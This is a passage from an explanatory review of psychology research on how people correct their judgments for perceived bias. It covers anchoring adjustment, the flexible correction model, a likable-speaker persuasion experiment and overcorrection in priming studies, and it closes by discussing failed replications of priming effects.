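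The ratings also suggest that a second condition was missing. Which warning participants read affected how they thought the anchor influenced other people, but had no detectable effect on how they thought it influenced them. Those who read the false warning rated the influence on others at 4.92, on the "decreased" side of the scale, while those who read a correct warning late in the task gave ratings of about 6.

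Study 5 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of not knowing a bias's size as neatly as its design suggests. Participants may have corrected too little because they couldn't tell how large their bias was, or because they hardly believed they had one. A more direct test would be to tell some participants the average size of the effect as well as its direction. This should bring them much closer to the control group if the first explanation is right, but help little if they still think of themselves as exceptions.

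### Doubt about which way to move

Participants in Study 5 probably had a good idea that the answer was below the anchor, since the anchor was about 1,930 and students who saw no anchor guessed about 220. With many anchors, the direction is less obvious. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), argue that uncertainty about which way to adjust explains why prizes rarely seem to help.

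According to the traditional explanation of anchoring, people start from the anchor and move away from it until they reach a number that seems reasonable, so they usually stop too soon. Anchoring researchers call this movement adjustment, but they mean a way of forming an estimate, whereas other research on correction uses the word for repairing a finished one. If the explanation is right, people who want to be accurate should move further from the anchor. Decades of experiments had found that they don't, at least when the experimenter provides the anchor. Many researchers concluded that people do not move away from such anchors at all, and that the anchor works by bringing to mind information consistent with it.

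Simmons and colleagues noticed that this argument assumes people always think they have stopped too soon. In their example, someone guesses the number of hairs on an average buffalo, starting from an anchor of 500,000, and tentatively says 520,000. If a prize then gave them a reason to reconsider, they would have no particular reason to go higher. They might worry that they had already gone too far, or that the true number was below 500,000, and move back.

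One experiment examined what people believe about their own estimates. In it, 179 undergraduates estimated two quantities, including the population of Colorado, for which the anchor was 10 million. Some participants first learned whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, and others had to decide this for themselves, as in most anchoring experiments. Everyone then said whether their own estimate was more likely to be too high or too low.

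When participants didn't know which direction to adjust, 31% thought they had stayed too close to the Colorado anchor, compared with 48% when they knew. The figures were 27% and 51% for the other question, which asked for the distance between two cities. A second experiment got a similar result with anchors that were obviously too low. When participants estimated Miami's average high temperature in August, 41% thought they had moved too little from an anchor of 86°F, compared with 60% for an anchor of 10°F.

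The next experiment, with 249 undergraduates, added a prize for accuracy. Participants estimated ten quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi River, which is 2,320 miles. The anchor for the river was 1,200 miles for some and 3,500 for others. Half of the participants learned whether each answer was above or below its anchor, and half could win $100 for the most accurate set of estimates.

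Simmons and colleagues measured anchoring by dividing the gap between the average estimates of the two anchor groups by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring effect = (average estimate with high anchor − average estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The result is 0 if the anchors don't affect estimates and 1 if estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. For example, if the anchors were 2,300 miles apart and estimates averaged 3,000 miles with the high anchor and 1,500 with the low one, the result would be 1,500/2,300, or about 0.65.

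The anchoring effect averaged 0.51 when participants didn't know whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, and 0.32 when they did. Part of this drop would occur without any extra effort, because a participant who learns that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles will no longer guess 900. The prize for accuracy is a better test of whether effort reduces anchoring. It reduced anchoring on all ten questions when participants knew which way to adjust, and made no difference on average when they didn't.

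Simmons and colleagues also had 127 undergraduates answer eight questions without any reward, then told them that accurate answers would improve their chances of winning a gift certificate and let them revise. When the anchor was implausible, such as 2005 for the year the television series *Seinfeld* first aired (it was 1989), participants moved further away from it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. When the anchor was plausible, such as 1995, they tended to move slightly back towards it.

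The same thing happened with an anchor that people supplied themselves. In an online experiment, Simmons and colleagues asked participants to estimate either the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human or the average body temperature of a bobcat. They expected both groups to start from normal human temperature, and analysed the 225 participants who knew that figure, said they had thought of it, and hadn't looked up the answer. Everyone knows that the human record must be above normal, but few know whether bobcats are warmer or cooler than humans. When offered a reward for accuracy, participants moved further from normal human temperature when estimating the record, but back towards it when estimating the bobcat's temperature.

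Some of these results are statistically marginal. The key comparison in the Mississippi experiment only just reached significance, and another experiment, with 57 students, relied on one-sided tests. But the pattern recurred in four experiments that varied people's certainty in different ways, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The experiments also show that motivation can make people seriously reconsider a number and still leave them close to the anchor, because they don't know how to adjust it.

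The direction in Wilson and Brekke's list is the direction of the bias, whereas Simmons and colleagues told these participants which side of the anchor the true answer was on. Knowing how a bias works in general, such as that anchors attract estimates, may not be enough to choose a direction unless the person also knows something about the answer. If the buffalo really has 300,000 hairs, someone who has guessed 520,000 and moves further from the anchor to be safe will make the guess worse.

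Doubt about direction is a less convincing explanation of Study 4. The students in Study 4 answered the same question about physicians as those in Study 5, so most of them presumably also thought the answer was well below 1,930. On Simmons and colleagues' account, the prize should have helped them, but it had no visible effect. Study 4 may have been too small to detect the benefit.

In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested a formal version of the traditional explanation of anchoring, that people move away from an anchor and stop too soon. If moving takes time, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. The researchers could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants in total, and they propose discarding the model in its current form.

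Two of the four studies are hard to interpret because the anchoring effect disappeared in them. Röseler and colleagues replaced the usual typed answers with a visual scale in one study and a choice between two options in the other, so that participants could respond faster. If the anchor had little effect on answers, the studies may not have reproduced the process the model describes.

The results are also less of a problem for Simmons and colleagues than the title might suggest. Röseler and colleagues report a lack of evidence for movement in a single direction, away from the anchor, and Simmons and colleagues had already argued that people move both ways. If participants are unsure where the answer lies, some will use extra time to move further out and others to come back, and the average may hardly change. The results would be a serious problem for Simmons and colleagues if time made no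 difference even to people who were certain of the direction. Röseler and colleagues still think that some model of adjustment is the most promising explanation of anchoring.

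## The flexible correction model

Participants in Study 5 of the anchoring experiments seem to have corrected in whichever direction the experimenter's warning suggested, whether or not the warning was true. The flexible correction model, a general account of correction by the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty, would explain this. In this model, people correct for the bias they believe they have, whatever their actual bias is.

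Wegener and Petty use the term "naive theory of bias" for a person's belief about how a factor sways their judgment. "Naive" means only that an ordinary person rather than a scientist holds the theory, which may well be right.

### The steps and what follows from them

*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) sets out the steps in correcting a judgment for bias. People must first be motivated and able to look for possible biases, and they must find one. They then need a theory of its direction and size, which they may already have or may form on the spot. Finally, they must be motivated and able to act on that theory.

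The steps look much like Wilson and Brekke's conditions, but theirs are conditions for a correction to succeed, so a person's idea of the bias has to be accurate. In the flexible correction model, a theory of the bias is enough to lead people to make a correction, even if the theory is wrong.

Even when people notice an influence on their judgment, they are unlikely to correct for it if it seems legitimate. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, compare priming experiments with survey interviews. Experimenters usually present the priming task and the later judgment as two unrelated studies, which implies that the first shouldn't affect the second. People in an interview know what the previous question was about, but they rarely correct for its influence because people in a conversation are expected to take account of what was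 just said.

Petty and colleagues think that a new correction takes effort but can become nearly automatic with practice. They also don't expect people to be able to report how they corrected a judgment, or even which theory they used.

In the earlier example, teachers who tried to allow for liking a student estimated the bias correctly on average, but in the flexible correction model their estimates come from naive theories, which may be wrong in any way. The invented numbers below illustrate what the model predicts if teachers act fully on their theories.

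| Actual bias (marks) | Bias the teacher believes in | Bias after correction | Effect of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 0 | Removes the bias |
| +10 | +4 | +6 | Leaves part of it |
| +10 | +15 | −5 | Reverses it |
| 0 | +10 | −10 | Creates a bias |
| +10 | −5 | +15 | Enlarges it |

The teachers in the first and fourth rows both take 10 marks off the essay of a student they like. The deduction removes a bias in one case and creates one in the other, and neither teacher can tell which they have done. The teacher in the last row believes they are too hard on their favourites, so they raise a mark that was already too high. Two teachers with opposite theories about their bias will therefore move the same mark in opposite directions.

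### Correction as subtraction

Earlier accounts treated correction as a kind of subtraction. The psychologist Leonard Martin proposed the first, the set/reset model, in 1986 to explain priming experiments. In this model, people who notice a prime about kindness try to leave whatever it brought to mind out of their impression of a stranger. But they find it hard to separate their reaction to the prime from their reaction to the stranger, so they may also leave out some kindness that the stranger really showed. This would explain why they can rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

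Bless and Schwarz's inclusion/exclusion model builds on this idea. They argue that information people leave out of their impression of a person or group can also become part of the standard they use to judge that person or group. For example, people who have been thinking about Richard Nixon trust politicians in general less, because Nixon is one of them, but trust Newt Gingrich more, because he is a different person and looks better next to Nixon.

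Martin's model begins with assimilation, so correction always moves a judgment away from the context. *The Flexible Correction Model*, a review by Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), points out that psychologists designed subtraction theories for the assimilation typical of early priming experiments. People who correct based on a theory of bias can also correct for contrast.

In an example from Bless and Schwarz, someone who has just rated the weather in Hawaii is about to give the weather in the Midwest a 3. They suspect that the Midwest seems bad only because Hawaii is so much better, so they raise the rating to 5, which moves it towards the context, Hawaii.

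In an earlier article with the same main title, *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) tested whether people make corrections of this kind. Their first experiment showed that people expect some contexts to produce assimilation and others to produce contrast, depending on what they are judging. The second used a context that participants expected to produce contrast. Participants given no instruction to correct showed contrast, while those told to correct for the context moved their ratings towards it.

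The third experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had only changed how they used the rating scale. After thinking about something extremely good, a person might mean something different by "good" without having changed their opinion. The fourth experiment produced the same corrections with subtler cues than an explicit instruction.

Wegener and Petty followed this with a 1995 article about the theories themselves. *Skin-Tone Bias and Bias Self-Correction Processes* (Taylor, 2021) describes two of its examples, both of which use attractive holiday destinations as the context. People expect that thinking about these places will make the weather in Midwestern cities seem worse, which is contrast. They also expect that thinking about the destinations' weather will make people who work there seem more satisfied with their jobs, which is assimilation. If people correct for what they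 expect, they should raise their ratings of Midwestern weather and lower their ratings of job satisfaction. Under an account in which correction always moves ratings away from the context, they would lower their ratings of Midwestern weather even further.

Petty and colleagues report that in the 1995 research, people's theories often predicted both the direction and the size of their corrections. They also report that people sometimes corrected when there was no bias, and so created one.

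The inclusion/exclusion model can perhaps explain some corrections towards the context. If people stop using Hawaii as their standard, the Midwest will look better. But this doesn't explain why people who believe in a larger bias should correct more.

Bless and Schwarz accept that people use both methods. They expect people to rely on a theory when they have no untainted information from which to recompute a judgment, or when they notice the influence only after they have made a judgment, which they can then adjust. They said in 2010 that nobody had systematically tested their suggestion about timing.

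### Does careful thought include correction?

People who think hard about a message are often less swayed by who delivers it. In several earlier experiments, a speaker's likability made no difference when the topic affected listeners personally or when they had to justify their judgments. A natural explanation is that careful people notice the speaker's influence and correct for it.

Petty and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Careful listeners may have so many reactions to the arguments that their feelings about the speaker hardly matter. Or they may treat the speaker's likability as one more argument and dismiss it as irrelevant. Neither explanation involves listeners estimating how much the speaker has swayed them and adjusting for it.

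Careful thought can also be biased. In an experiment Petty and three other colleagues published in 1993, students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in either a pleasant or a neutral mood. The pleasant mood improved their opinion of the product whether or not they had a reason to think carefully about it. Students who did think carefully liked the product more because the mood gave them more favourable thoughts about it. They had no reason to distrust these thoughts, which seemed to be about the product rather than their mood.

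Petty and colleagues therefore proposed that examining arguments and correcting for bias are separate efforts. They ran two experiments at Ohio State University to test this.

### The likable and the dislikable speaker

In Study 1, 120 undergraduates read what they believed was the transcript of a campus radio broadcast. It began with an interview with a college official who used to work at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's rival. In one version, the official was likable and praised Ohio State's students as more engaged than Michigan's. In the other, the official called Ohio State's students less mature.

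The official then argued that final-year students should have to pass comprehensive exams to graduate. Some participants read four strong arguments, such as the claim that starting salaries had risen by more than $4,000 at institutions with these exams. Others read four weak ones, such as the claim that the exams motivate students by making them more anxious.

Just before participants gave their opinion of the exams, half of them read and heard a warning that information unrelated to the speech might influence them, along with a request not to let factors such as their opinion of the speaker affect their ratings.

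| Average opinion of the exams | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Likable speaker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.18 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Warning | −0.07 | 0.23 | −0.30 |

*Scores are standardised, so zero is about average and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.*

The warning significantly reduced the likable speaker's advantage, from 0.53 to −0.30, a change of 0.83. Evidence for the original bias is weaker, because the advantage of 0.53 fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Petty and colleagues write that the advantage disappeared and slightly reversed after the warning, so the −0.30 is not strong evidence of overcorrection.

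Most of the change came from participants who had read the dislikable speaker's message. The warning raised their support for the exams by 0.58. It lowered support among those with the likable speaker by 0.25, which was not significant. Petty and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the likable speaker had little influence on them, since many disliked the proposal anyway. Or they may have been more concerned about being unfair to someone they disliked. The study had no group without a speaker, so it cannot show whether the likable speaker had gained support, the dislikable one had lost it, or both.

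Petty and colleagues also used the arguments to check how carefully participants had thought about the speech, since people who think carefully should respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. Average support was 0.29 after the strong arguments and −0.29 after the weak ones, and the warning did not detectably change this gap. Participants had apparently corrected for the speaker without thinking more carefully about the arguments.

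This was partly because the warning came after participants had finished reading. It could not change how they read the speech, although they could still have reconsidered it. Petty and colleagues limit their conclusion to warnings that follow a message. A warning beforehand might make people both read more carefully and correct more.

### Correcting for a bias that was not there

Study 2 tested whether careful readers had already corrected for the speaker. It used the same interview, with only the strong arguments. Some of the 56 participants read that the exams might begin the following year, when they would probably have to take them, and had only a one-digit number to remember. The rest read that the exams might begin in ten years, and had to remember a seven-digit number. The first group had more reason and more opportunity to read carefully.

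Participants rated the exams on four scales from −4 to 4, and Petty and colleagues added the four ratings together. Among participants who received no warning, the inattentive readers gave the exams an average total of 12.14 when the speaker was likable and 6.00 when the speaker was dislikable. The attentive readers' averages were 9.00 and 8.43.

The speaker had almost no effect on the attentive readers. If they had already corrected for the speaker, a warning should have led to little further correction. If they had simply been thinking about the exams, they might have taken the warning as a sign that they were biased and started correcting.

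The warning did lead to correction, and Petty and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on how attentively participants had read. Across both kinds of reader, it raised support for the exams from 7.21 to 11.64 after the dislikable speaker and lowered it from 10.57 to 9.29 after the likable one. The likable speaker went from an advantage of about 3.4 points to a disadvantage of about 2.3, a change of 5.7.

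Suppose the warning changed the advantage by this amount in both groups:

| Readers | Advantage without a warning | Estimated change | Estimated advantage with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 6.1 | −5.7 | 0.4 |
| Attentive | 0.6 | −5.7 | −5.1 |

The same correction would almost exactly cancel the inattentive readers' bias. The attentive readers had hardly any bias to correct, so they would end up nearly as biased as the inattentive readers had been at the start, but in favour of the speaker they disliked. Petty and colleagues report that attentive readers who received the warning did find the dislikable speaker more persuasive.

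The exact figures in the last column are much less certain. The eight conditions had only about seven participants each, too few to show that the two groups corrected by the same amount. Even the overall change of 5.7 points is imprecise. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to about 10. For the attentive readers alone, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, so a change of 5.7 would not be statistically significant.

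Participants also rated, from 1 to 11, how hard they had tried to ignore their personal reactions to the speaker. The average was 8.2 with the warning and 6.9 without it. Attentive readers did not report trying harder than inattentive ones, which supports the idea that they hadn't been correcting. But 6.9 is fairly high for people who hadn't been asked to ignore anything, so some may have given the answer that sounded fair.

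Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that people can attend closely to arguments without correcting for bias, and vice versa. In Study 1, participants corrected without a detectable increase in their attention to the arguments. In Study 2, participants who had read attentively still made a correction when someone suggested it. A student can learn a lot about the exams by reading the speech carefully without learning anything about how much the speaker has affected their judgment.

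The studies are weaker evidence for naive theories in particular, because Petty and colleagues did not measure what participants believed about likable and dislikable speakers. Martin's set/reset model could also explain the attentive readers' overcorrection. Participants who tried to leave out their reactions to the dislikable speaker may also have left out some genuine objections to the exams. The 1993 experiments are harder to explain this way, because their participants corrected towards the context.

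### When drawing attention to an influence reverses it

By contrast, an older theory of persuasion predicts that noticing a speaker's likability makes the speaker more persuasive. Its supporters argued that people often rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting speakers they like. Anything that brings the rule to mind should then increase its effect. An advertiser who prints a large colour photograph of an attractive person, instead of a small black-and-white one, is counting on this.

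Petty and colleagues don't dispute that this can happen. Their results suggest that it depends on whether people see the trait as a reason to agree or as a source of bias. If they see it as a source of bias, drawing their attention to the trait can weaken or even reverse its effect.

Petty and colleagues also found a case in which a warning had no effect. About midway through the planned run of Study 2, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team for the second year in a row and nearly ended Ohio State's chance of a national championship. The speaker in the experiment had worked at Michigan, so the researchers analysed the sessions after the defeat separately from the main results.

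These later participants said they made less effort to ignore their reactions to the speaker. They rated their effort at 4.9 on average, compared with 7.5 among participants before the defeat. The average was hardly any higher with the warning (5.1) than without it (4.8), and the warning had no effect on their opinion of the exams.

In this group, the speaker's likability seemed to matter more to participants who expected to take the exams themselves, although this result was only marginally significant. Petty and colleagues suspect that intense dislike of the speaker led these participants to think up objections to the speech. If so, paying more attention made them more biased.

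Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for very strong feelings, perhaps because the feelings seem justified. Someone who thinks a Michigan man deserves a hostile hearing doesn't regard their hostility as an unwanted influence. They might accept that it lowered their opinion of the exams and still see nothing to correct.

This is a plausible interpretation of an unplanned event. Petty and colleagues could not assign participants to take part before or after the match, and students who sign up for experiments late in a term may be less willing to follow instructions. The defeat also left Study 2 with a smaller main sample than planned.

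### Later tests

To test the model directly, researchers have to measure people's theories of bias and see whether those theories predict how people correct their judgments. Petty and colleagues describe an unpublished 1996 study of this kind, in which Wegener and three colleagues played participants a persuasive message through heavy static. Earlier in the session, in what seemed to be a separate study, participants had said how they thought noise affects people's reactions to speakers and messages. The researchers then warned everyone about bias. Participants who thought that noise turns people against a speaker or message gave more favourable ratings, as if to make up for it. Because everyone was warned, the study cannot show how these participants would have rated the message without a warning.

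*Dimensional range overlap model for explanation of contextual priming effects*, a doctoral dissertation that Wegener supervised, reports studies that primed participants and asked them to judge products. Participants did not correct in every condition, but every significant correction ran opposite to the uncorrected effect. This fits the model, though chance could produce some of the same pattern. If the uncorrected ratings in a sample happen to be too high, the corrected ratings will tend to be lower even if nobody corrected anything.

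In *When the expectations from a message will not be realized*, Handley, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) looked for corrections that people make without a warning. Students read either that a new "simulated alcohol" drink put people in a pleasant mood or that it put them in an unpleasant one. In the first experiment they then wrote a letter about something frustrating, and in the second about something happy. Next they tried the drink, which was orange juice mixed with flat tonic water. Afterwards, they rated how the drink had made them feel and how far they agreed that people tend to experience the mood they expect.

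Students who gave little support to this belief reported feelings that matched the message. Those who supported it more strongly did not, as if they had allowed for the effect of their expectations. But the experiments had only 21 and 47 participants, and the key result in the first was marginal. The students who held the belief may also have differed in other ways, such as being harder to influence in general.

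The second experiment also tested whether distraction prevents correction by playing some students a loud recorded conversation while they rated the drink. If the distraction had stopped only correction, those who believed in the power of expectations should have followed the message like everyone else. Instead, the message had no significant effect on any of the distracted students. Handley and colleagues suggest that these students could not keep their expectations in mind either. That may be true, but it means the experiment doesn't cleanly show that correction takes effort.

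Taylor's study, an undergraduate thesis that Wegener supervised, gave the model less support. 233 undergraduates rated a Black candidate for an internship. The CV was the same for everyone, but the candidate had either lighter or darker skin. The students then said how much various features, including skin tone, had influenced their rating. Finally, they read one of two warnings about the candidate's appearance and rated the candidate again.

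At first, the lighter-skinned candidate received an average rating of 5.05 out of 7 and the darker-skinned candidate 4.93, which was not a significant difference. After the warning, participants raised their ratings by an average of 0.24. The increase did not differ significantly between the candidates or between the two warnings, and participants' theories about skin tone did not predict it.

However, the theories were unlikely to predict anything, because hardly anyone reported an influence. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average reported effect of skin tone was 0.07 for the lighter-skinned candidate and 0.04 for the darker-skinned one. Taylor suggests that participants may have been unwilling to admit that a Black candidate's appearance had affected them. They may also have corrected for it in their first rating. The study also had no group that rated the candidate twice without a warning,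 so the increase may have had nothing to do with the warning.

If the warning did cause the increase, the correction would have done little to help an employer choose between the two candidates, because raising both ratings by a similar amount leaves any unfair gap between them nearly unchanged. Ms Green could have the same problem if a warning about bias made her more generous to every candidate she interviewed.

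All three studies that measured theories relied on beliefs that participants already had or were willing to report. An experimenter can avoid this reliance by randomly assigning people different theories, as Wilson and colleagues did with the true and false warnings in Study 5. Unless participants were only trying to please the experimenter, the gap between the groups' estimates supports the model's claim that opposite theories lead to different corrections, even when the actual bias is the same.

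## Overcorrection

People who overestimate a bias when correcting for it go too far and end up biased in the opposite direction. To show overcorrection, an experimenter has to know what the judgment would have been without the influence. A large correction is not enough evidence, because the original bias may have been even larger.

### How an experiment can show it

The most direct way to detect overcorrection is to include a control group that is not exposed to the influence. Suppose this group rates a stranger's kindness 6 out of 10, while people who have just read words about kindness rate it 7. A third group that reads the same words but notices their influence has undercorrected if its rating is 6.5 and overcorrected if its rating is 5.

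Experimenters can also manage without a control group if they use two opposite influences. Say that positive words raise a rating by a and negative words lower it by b, so the two groups end up a + b apart. People who notice the words then correct. Those who saw positive words lower their ratings by c, and those who saw negative words raise theirs by d. The gap between the groups becomes:

(a + b) − (c + d)

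If the gap turns negative, the two corrections together are larger than the two biases together, so at least one group must have overcorrected, though the reversal alone is not enough to tell which. Noticing the words might also make everybody more generous, but that would raise both groups' ratings equally and leave the gap unchanged, so it could not explain the reversal.

Either result shows that a judgment has gone past where it would have been without the influence, but not that anyone was trying to correct the judgment.

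### Contrast without correction

Bless and Schwarz describe an experiment by Bless and Michaela Wänke that produced a reversal even though participants had no reason to correct anything. All participants saw the same list of television programmes, which were moderately typical of television. Some had to pick two that were "typically favourable", and others two that were "typically unfavourable". Two further groups picked programmes that were "atypically" favourable or unfavourable.

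The word "typical" or "atypical" made no difference to which programmes people chose, but it changed their opinion of television. People who had picked good programmes rated television more highly than people who had picked bad ones when the programmes were described as typical, and less highly when they were described as atypical. People who think of a good programme as an exception leave it out of their idea of television, or compare the rest of television with it.

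Contrast can also come from the rules of conversation. Answering a question about one part of life usually shifts a later answer about life as a whole in the same direction. Strack and colleagues cite earlier work in which this effect reversed when the experimenters presented the two questions as belonging together. Bless and Schwarz explain that people avoid repeating what they have just said. Someone who has already described their marriage may take a question about their life to mean everything except the marriage.

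Bless and Schwarz cite two studies that even reported contrast from primes people saw too briefly to identify, and so could hardly have corrected for. One, by Diederik Stapel and a colleague, is poor evidence because Stapel has a record of fraud, but the other is a separate study from 1994.

A reversal therefore counts as overcorrection only if there is further reason to think people were correcting. In priming experiments, the usual reason is that the reversal appears when people are aware of the prime.

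### Reversals in priming experiments

Leonard Martin's set/reset model grew out of this kind of reversal. In his 1983 doctoral dissertation, *Categorization and Differentiation*, he had already used the concepts of setting, resetting and comparison to analyse how context affects impressions of people. In experiments he published in 1986, participants interrupted during a priming task judged a person in line with the prime. Those who felt they had finished the task showed contrast, although both groups had seen the same information.

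In 1987, Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh found that participants who could recall the primes tended to show contrast, while those who couldn't tended to show assimilation. This fits the idea that people correct for primes they are aware of. But Strack and colleagues point out that people who think harder about a judgment may be more likely both to show contrast and to remember the primes. If so, memory would not be the cause. Martin's experiments did not settle this either, because he varied whether people finished the task, not whether they remembered it.

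Strack and colleagues therefore reminded half of their participants of the primes. They recruited 83 students for a study of "perception and cognition" and gave all the instructions on tape. In the first task, participants heard ten tones, each with a word before and after it. They marked each tone as high or low and wrote down the word that came before it. Four of these words were adjectives, which meant something like "helpful" for half of the participants and "dishonourable" for the rest. Participants then circled the numbers in a list that were divisible by seven.

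Next, half of them had 40 seconds to answer four questions about the first task. The questions asked whether they had been able to tell the tones apart, how many adjectives and nouns there had been, and how well they remembered which adjectives and which nouns went with high tones. Nothing in them suggested that the words might bias anyone. (Bless and Schwarz later described the reminder as a request to list the words, but it was less direct than that.)

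Finally, all participants heard about Thomas, a student who worked as a research assistant and had access to the staff's offices and desks. His roommate had failed an exam and was afraid of failing again, so Thomas gave him some of the questions in advance, which was both helpful and dishonest. Participants rated how likeable Thomas was, described him in a sentence or less, and rated him on a scale from dishonest to helpful. Later, two raters who did not know which words each participant had seen scored the descriptions from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

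| Average judgment of Thomas | Positive words | Negative words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–9), no reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 | 1.15 |
| Likeability, reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |
| Helpful rather than dishonest (1–9), no reminder | 6.15 | 4.60 | 1.55 |
| Helpful rather than dishonest, reminder | 5.65 | 6.91 | −1.26 |
| Free description (1–5), no reminder | 2.87 | 1.85 | 1.02 |
| Free description, reminder | 2.55 | 2.57 | −0.02 |

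*Based on 81 participants, after the removal of two who mentioned the suspected influence when the experimenters probed for it.*

The reminder changed the gap in likeability ratings by 2.50 points, more than twice the original bias of 1.15. Both the bias and its reversal were statistically significant. Most of the change came from participants who had seen negative words, whose ratings rose by 2.00. Even if the negative words had caused the whole original gap, these participants would have overcorrected by 0.85. Ratings fell by only 0.50 among participants who had seen positive words. No group rated Thomas without primes, so it is impossible to say whether that drop was too large or too small.

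This way of dividing up the change assumes that the reminder did not make participants more generous in general. It may have, since reminded participants liked Thomas more overall, by a margin that just missed significance, but the reversal would stand either way.

Strack and colleagues think participants corrected more for the negative words because people assume that others are basically decent. A good impression of Thomas then seems normal, while a bad one seems to come from the words. They cite two studies by Robert Wyer and his associates in which participants who had to disregard some of a person's behaviour also corrected more when the behaviour was bad.

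The evidence that participants were correcting their judgments is weaker than the evidence for the reversal. No one volunteered a suspicion about the study, and the only two participants who mentioned the influence when probed were excluded from the results. The other 81 either corrected without being able to report it, which the flexible correction model allows, or did not correct at all.

Strack and colleagues also write that they had not predicted the reversal, although their results section presents it as part of the hypothesis. The reversal agreed with what Martin and Lombardi's group had found, but because it was unexpected, it needs replication more than most results do. It did not appear in the free descriptions, where the reminder only removed the bias.

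### Three explanations of the reversal

Set/reset, inclusion/exclusion and theory-based adjustment can each explain why a reminder would make "dishonourable" words improve people's opinion of Thomas.

Under the set/reset model, reminded participants discard too much. Some of their thoughts of dishonesty are a fair reaction to the story, since Thomas did pass on exam questions, but participants discard these along with the thoughts that came from the words.

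Under the inclusion/exclusion model, people may also use the discarded words as the standard for judging Thomas. Helping a roommate to cheat then looks like a minor lapse compared with truly dishonourable conduct.

If participants instead base their correction on a theory, they raise Thomas's rating too far because they overestimate how much the words have lowered their opinion of him.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs more than one judgment. Suppose participants who had seen the negative words also had to rate a second student, whose story had nothing to do with honesty. The explanations would lead to different expectations:

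| Explanation | Other judgments of Thomas | The second student | Size of the correction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set/reset | Reversed as well | No reversal, since there is no fair reaction to discard by mistake | How much of their own reaction people discard |
| Inclusion/exclusion, with the words as a standard | Reversed if people use the same standard | Reversed if people use the same standard | How many words people exclude and how extreme they are |
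| Theory-based adjustment | Still biased, unless people adjust them too | Reversed only if people think the words biased this judgment too | How large people believe the bias is |

The free descriptions of Thomas are the closest the 1993 data come to such a test, and they do not match the first or third row very well. Under set/reset, the descriptions should show a reversal. Under adjustment, they should show the original bias, unless participants also adjusted their wording. The descriptions showed no difference. The inclusion/exclusion model might accommodate this, because a rating scale requires a standard of comparison and a short description may not. But a single sentence is a crude measure, and Strack and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions differed reliably from the ratings. They thought adjustment was the likely explanation.

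The reversal from assimilation to contrast seems to take effort. In one experiment on the set/reset model, distracted participants judged a person in line with a blatant prime, while participants who could concentrate showed contrast. In another, participants showed contrast if they expected someone to examine their individual ratings, but assimilation if they thought their ratings would be averaged with other people's. These results count against the idea that people automatically compare everything with whatever they saw last, but they don't distinguish set/reset from theory-based adjustment, because both involve effort.

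The best evidence that people use theories of bias to correct their judgments is still Petty and Wegener's finding that people who expect a contrast effect shift their judgments towards the context. This shows that people can correct on the basis of a theory, but not that they did so in the priming studies after being reminded of some adjectives, so whether such theories explain the priming reversals is still an open question.

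### Whether the primes had an effect to correct

All three explanations depend on the assumption that primes like these affect judgments. The best-known evidence was a 1979 study by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer. Participants unscrambled sets of words into sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those who had unscrambled more hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

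In 2018, researchers repeated the experiment in 26 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*. Participants given 80% hostile sentences rated the man only 0.08 points more hostile than those given 20% (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16). When they rated individual actions that might or might not be hostile, the difference was just as small but in the opposite direction.

Critics could object that the 2018 participants sat in lecture halls in groups of at least 50, whereas Srull and Wyer had tested four to eight people at a time. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore tried again in 2021 with 29 research teams and quiet laboratories, in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. Each team ran a close copy of the original and a version with materials it had developed for its own students. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations in the close copies (2,123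 participants) and about 0.06 in the new versions (2,579 participants). Neither differed significantly from zero.

McCarthy and colleagues also asked participants how much they thought the sentences had influenced them. If people correct for primes they are aware of, those who felt more influenced should have shown less assimilation, or even contrast. Both versions showed a slight trend in this direction, but neither trend was significant.

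Primes other than hostile sentences have also failed to replicate. Another *Registered Replication Report*, with 23 laboratories and 4,493 participants, tested whether thinking about professors improves people's scores on a trivia quiz and found no overall difference.

Strack and colleagues used tones and single adjectives rather than scrambled sentences, and their primes were about honesty and helpfulness. McCarthy and colleagues accept that their results are less informative about experiments that differ more from Srull and Wyer's. But they now doubt that brief exposure to a few words measurably affects a single judgment made shortly afterwards, and the bias in the Thomas experiment was that kind of effect.

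The experiment's small size is another reason for doubt. A 2004 review, which McCarthy and colleagues cite, put the average effect of priming on judgments of other people at 0.35 standard deviations. Even if that were right, an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect the effect less than one time in five. The test statistics for Thomas's likeability imply a bias of about 0.67 standard deviations without the reminder and a reversal of about 0.78 with it. Both figures are probably overestimates. The 95% confidence interval for the reversal runs from about 0.3 to about 2.4 points on the nine-point scale.

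None of the large replications reminded participants of the primes before they made their judgments, so none of them tested the reversal. The reversal may be real even if the original bias is not, because participants who remembered the words might have overcorrected by adjusting for an influence that the words never had. Or the reversal may be a chance result as well. Several research groups reported similar reversals, which is somewhat reassuring, but several groups also reported the priming effects that later failed to replicate.

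### Overcorrection without priming

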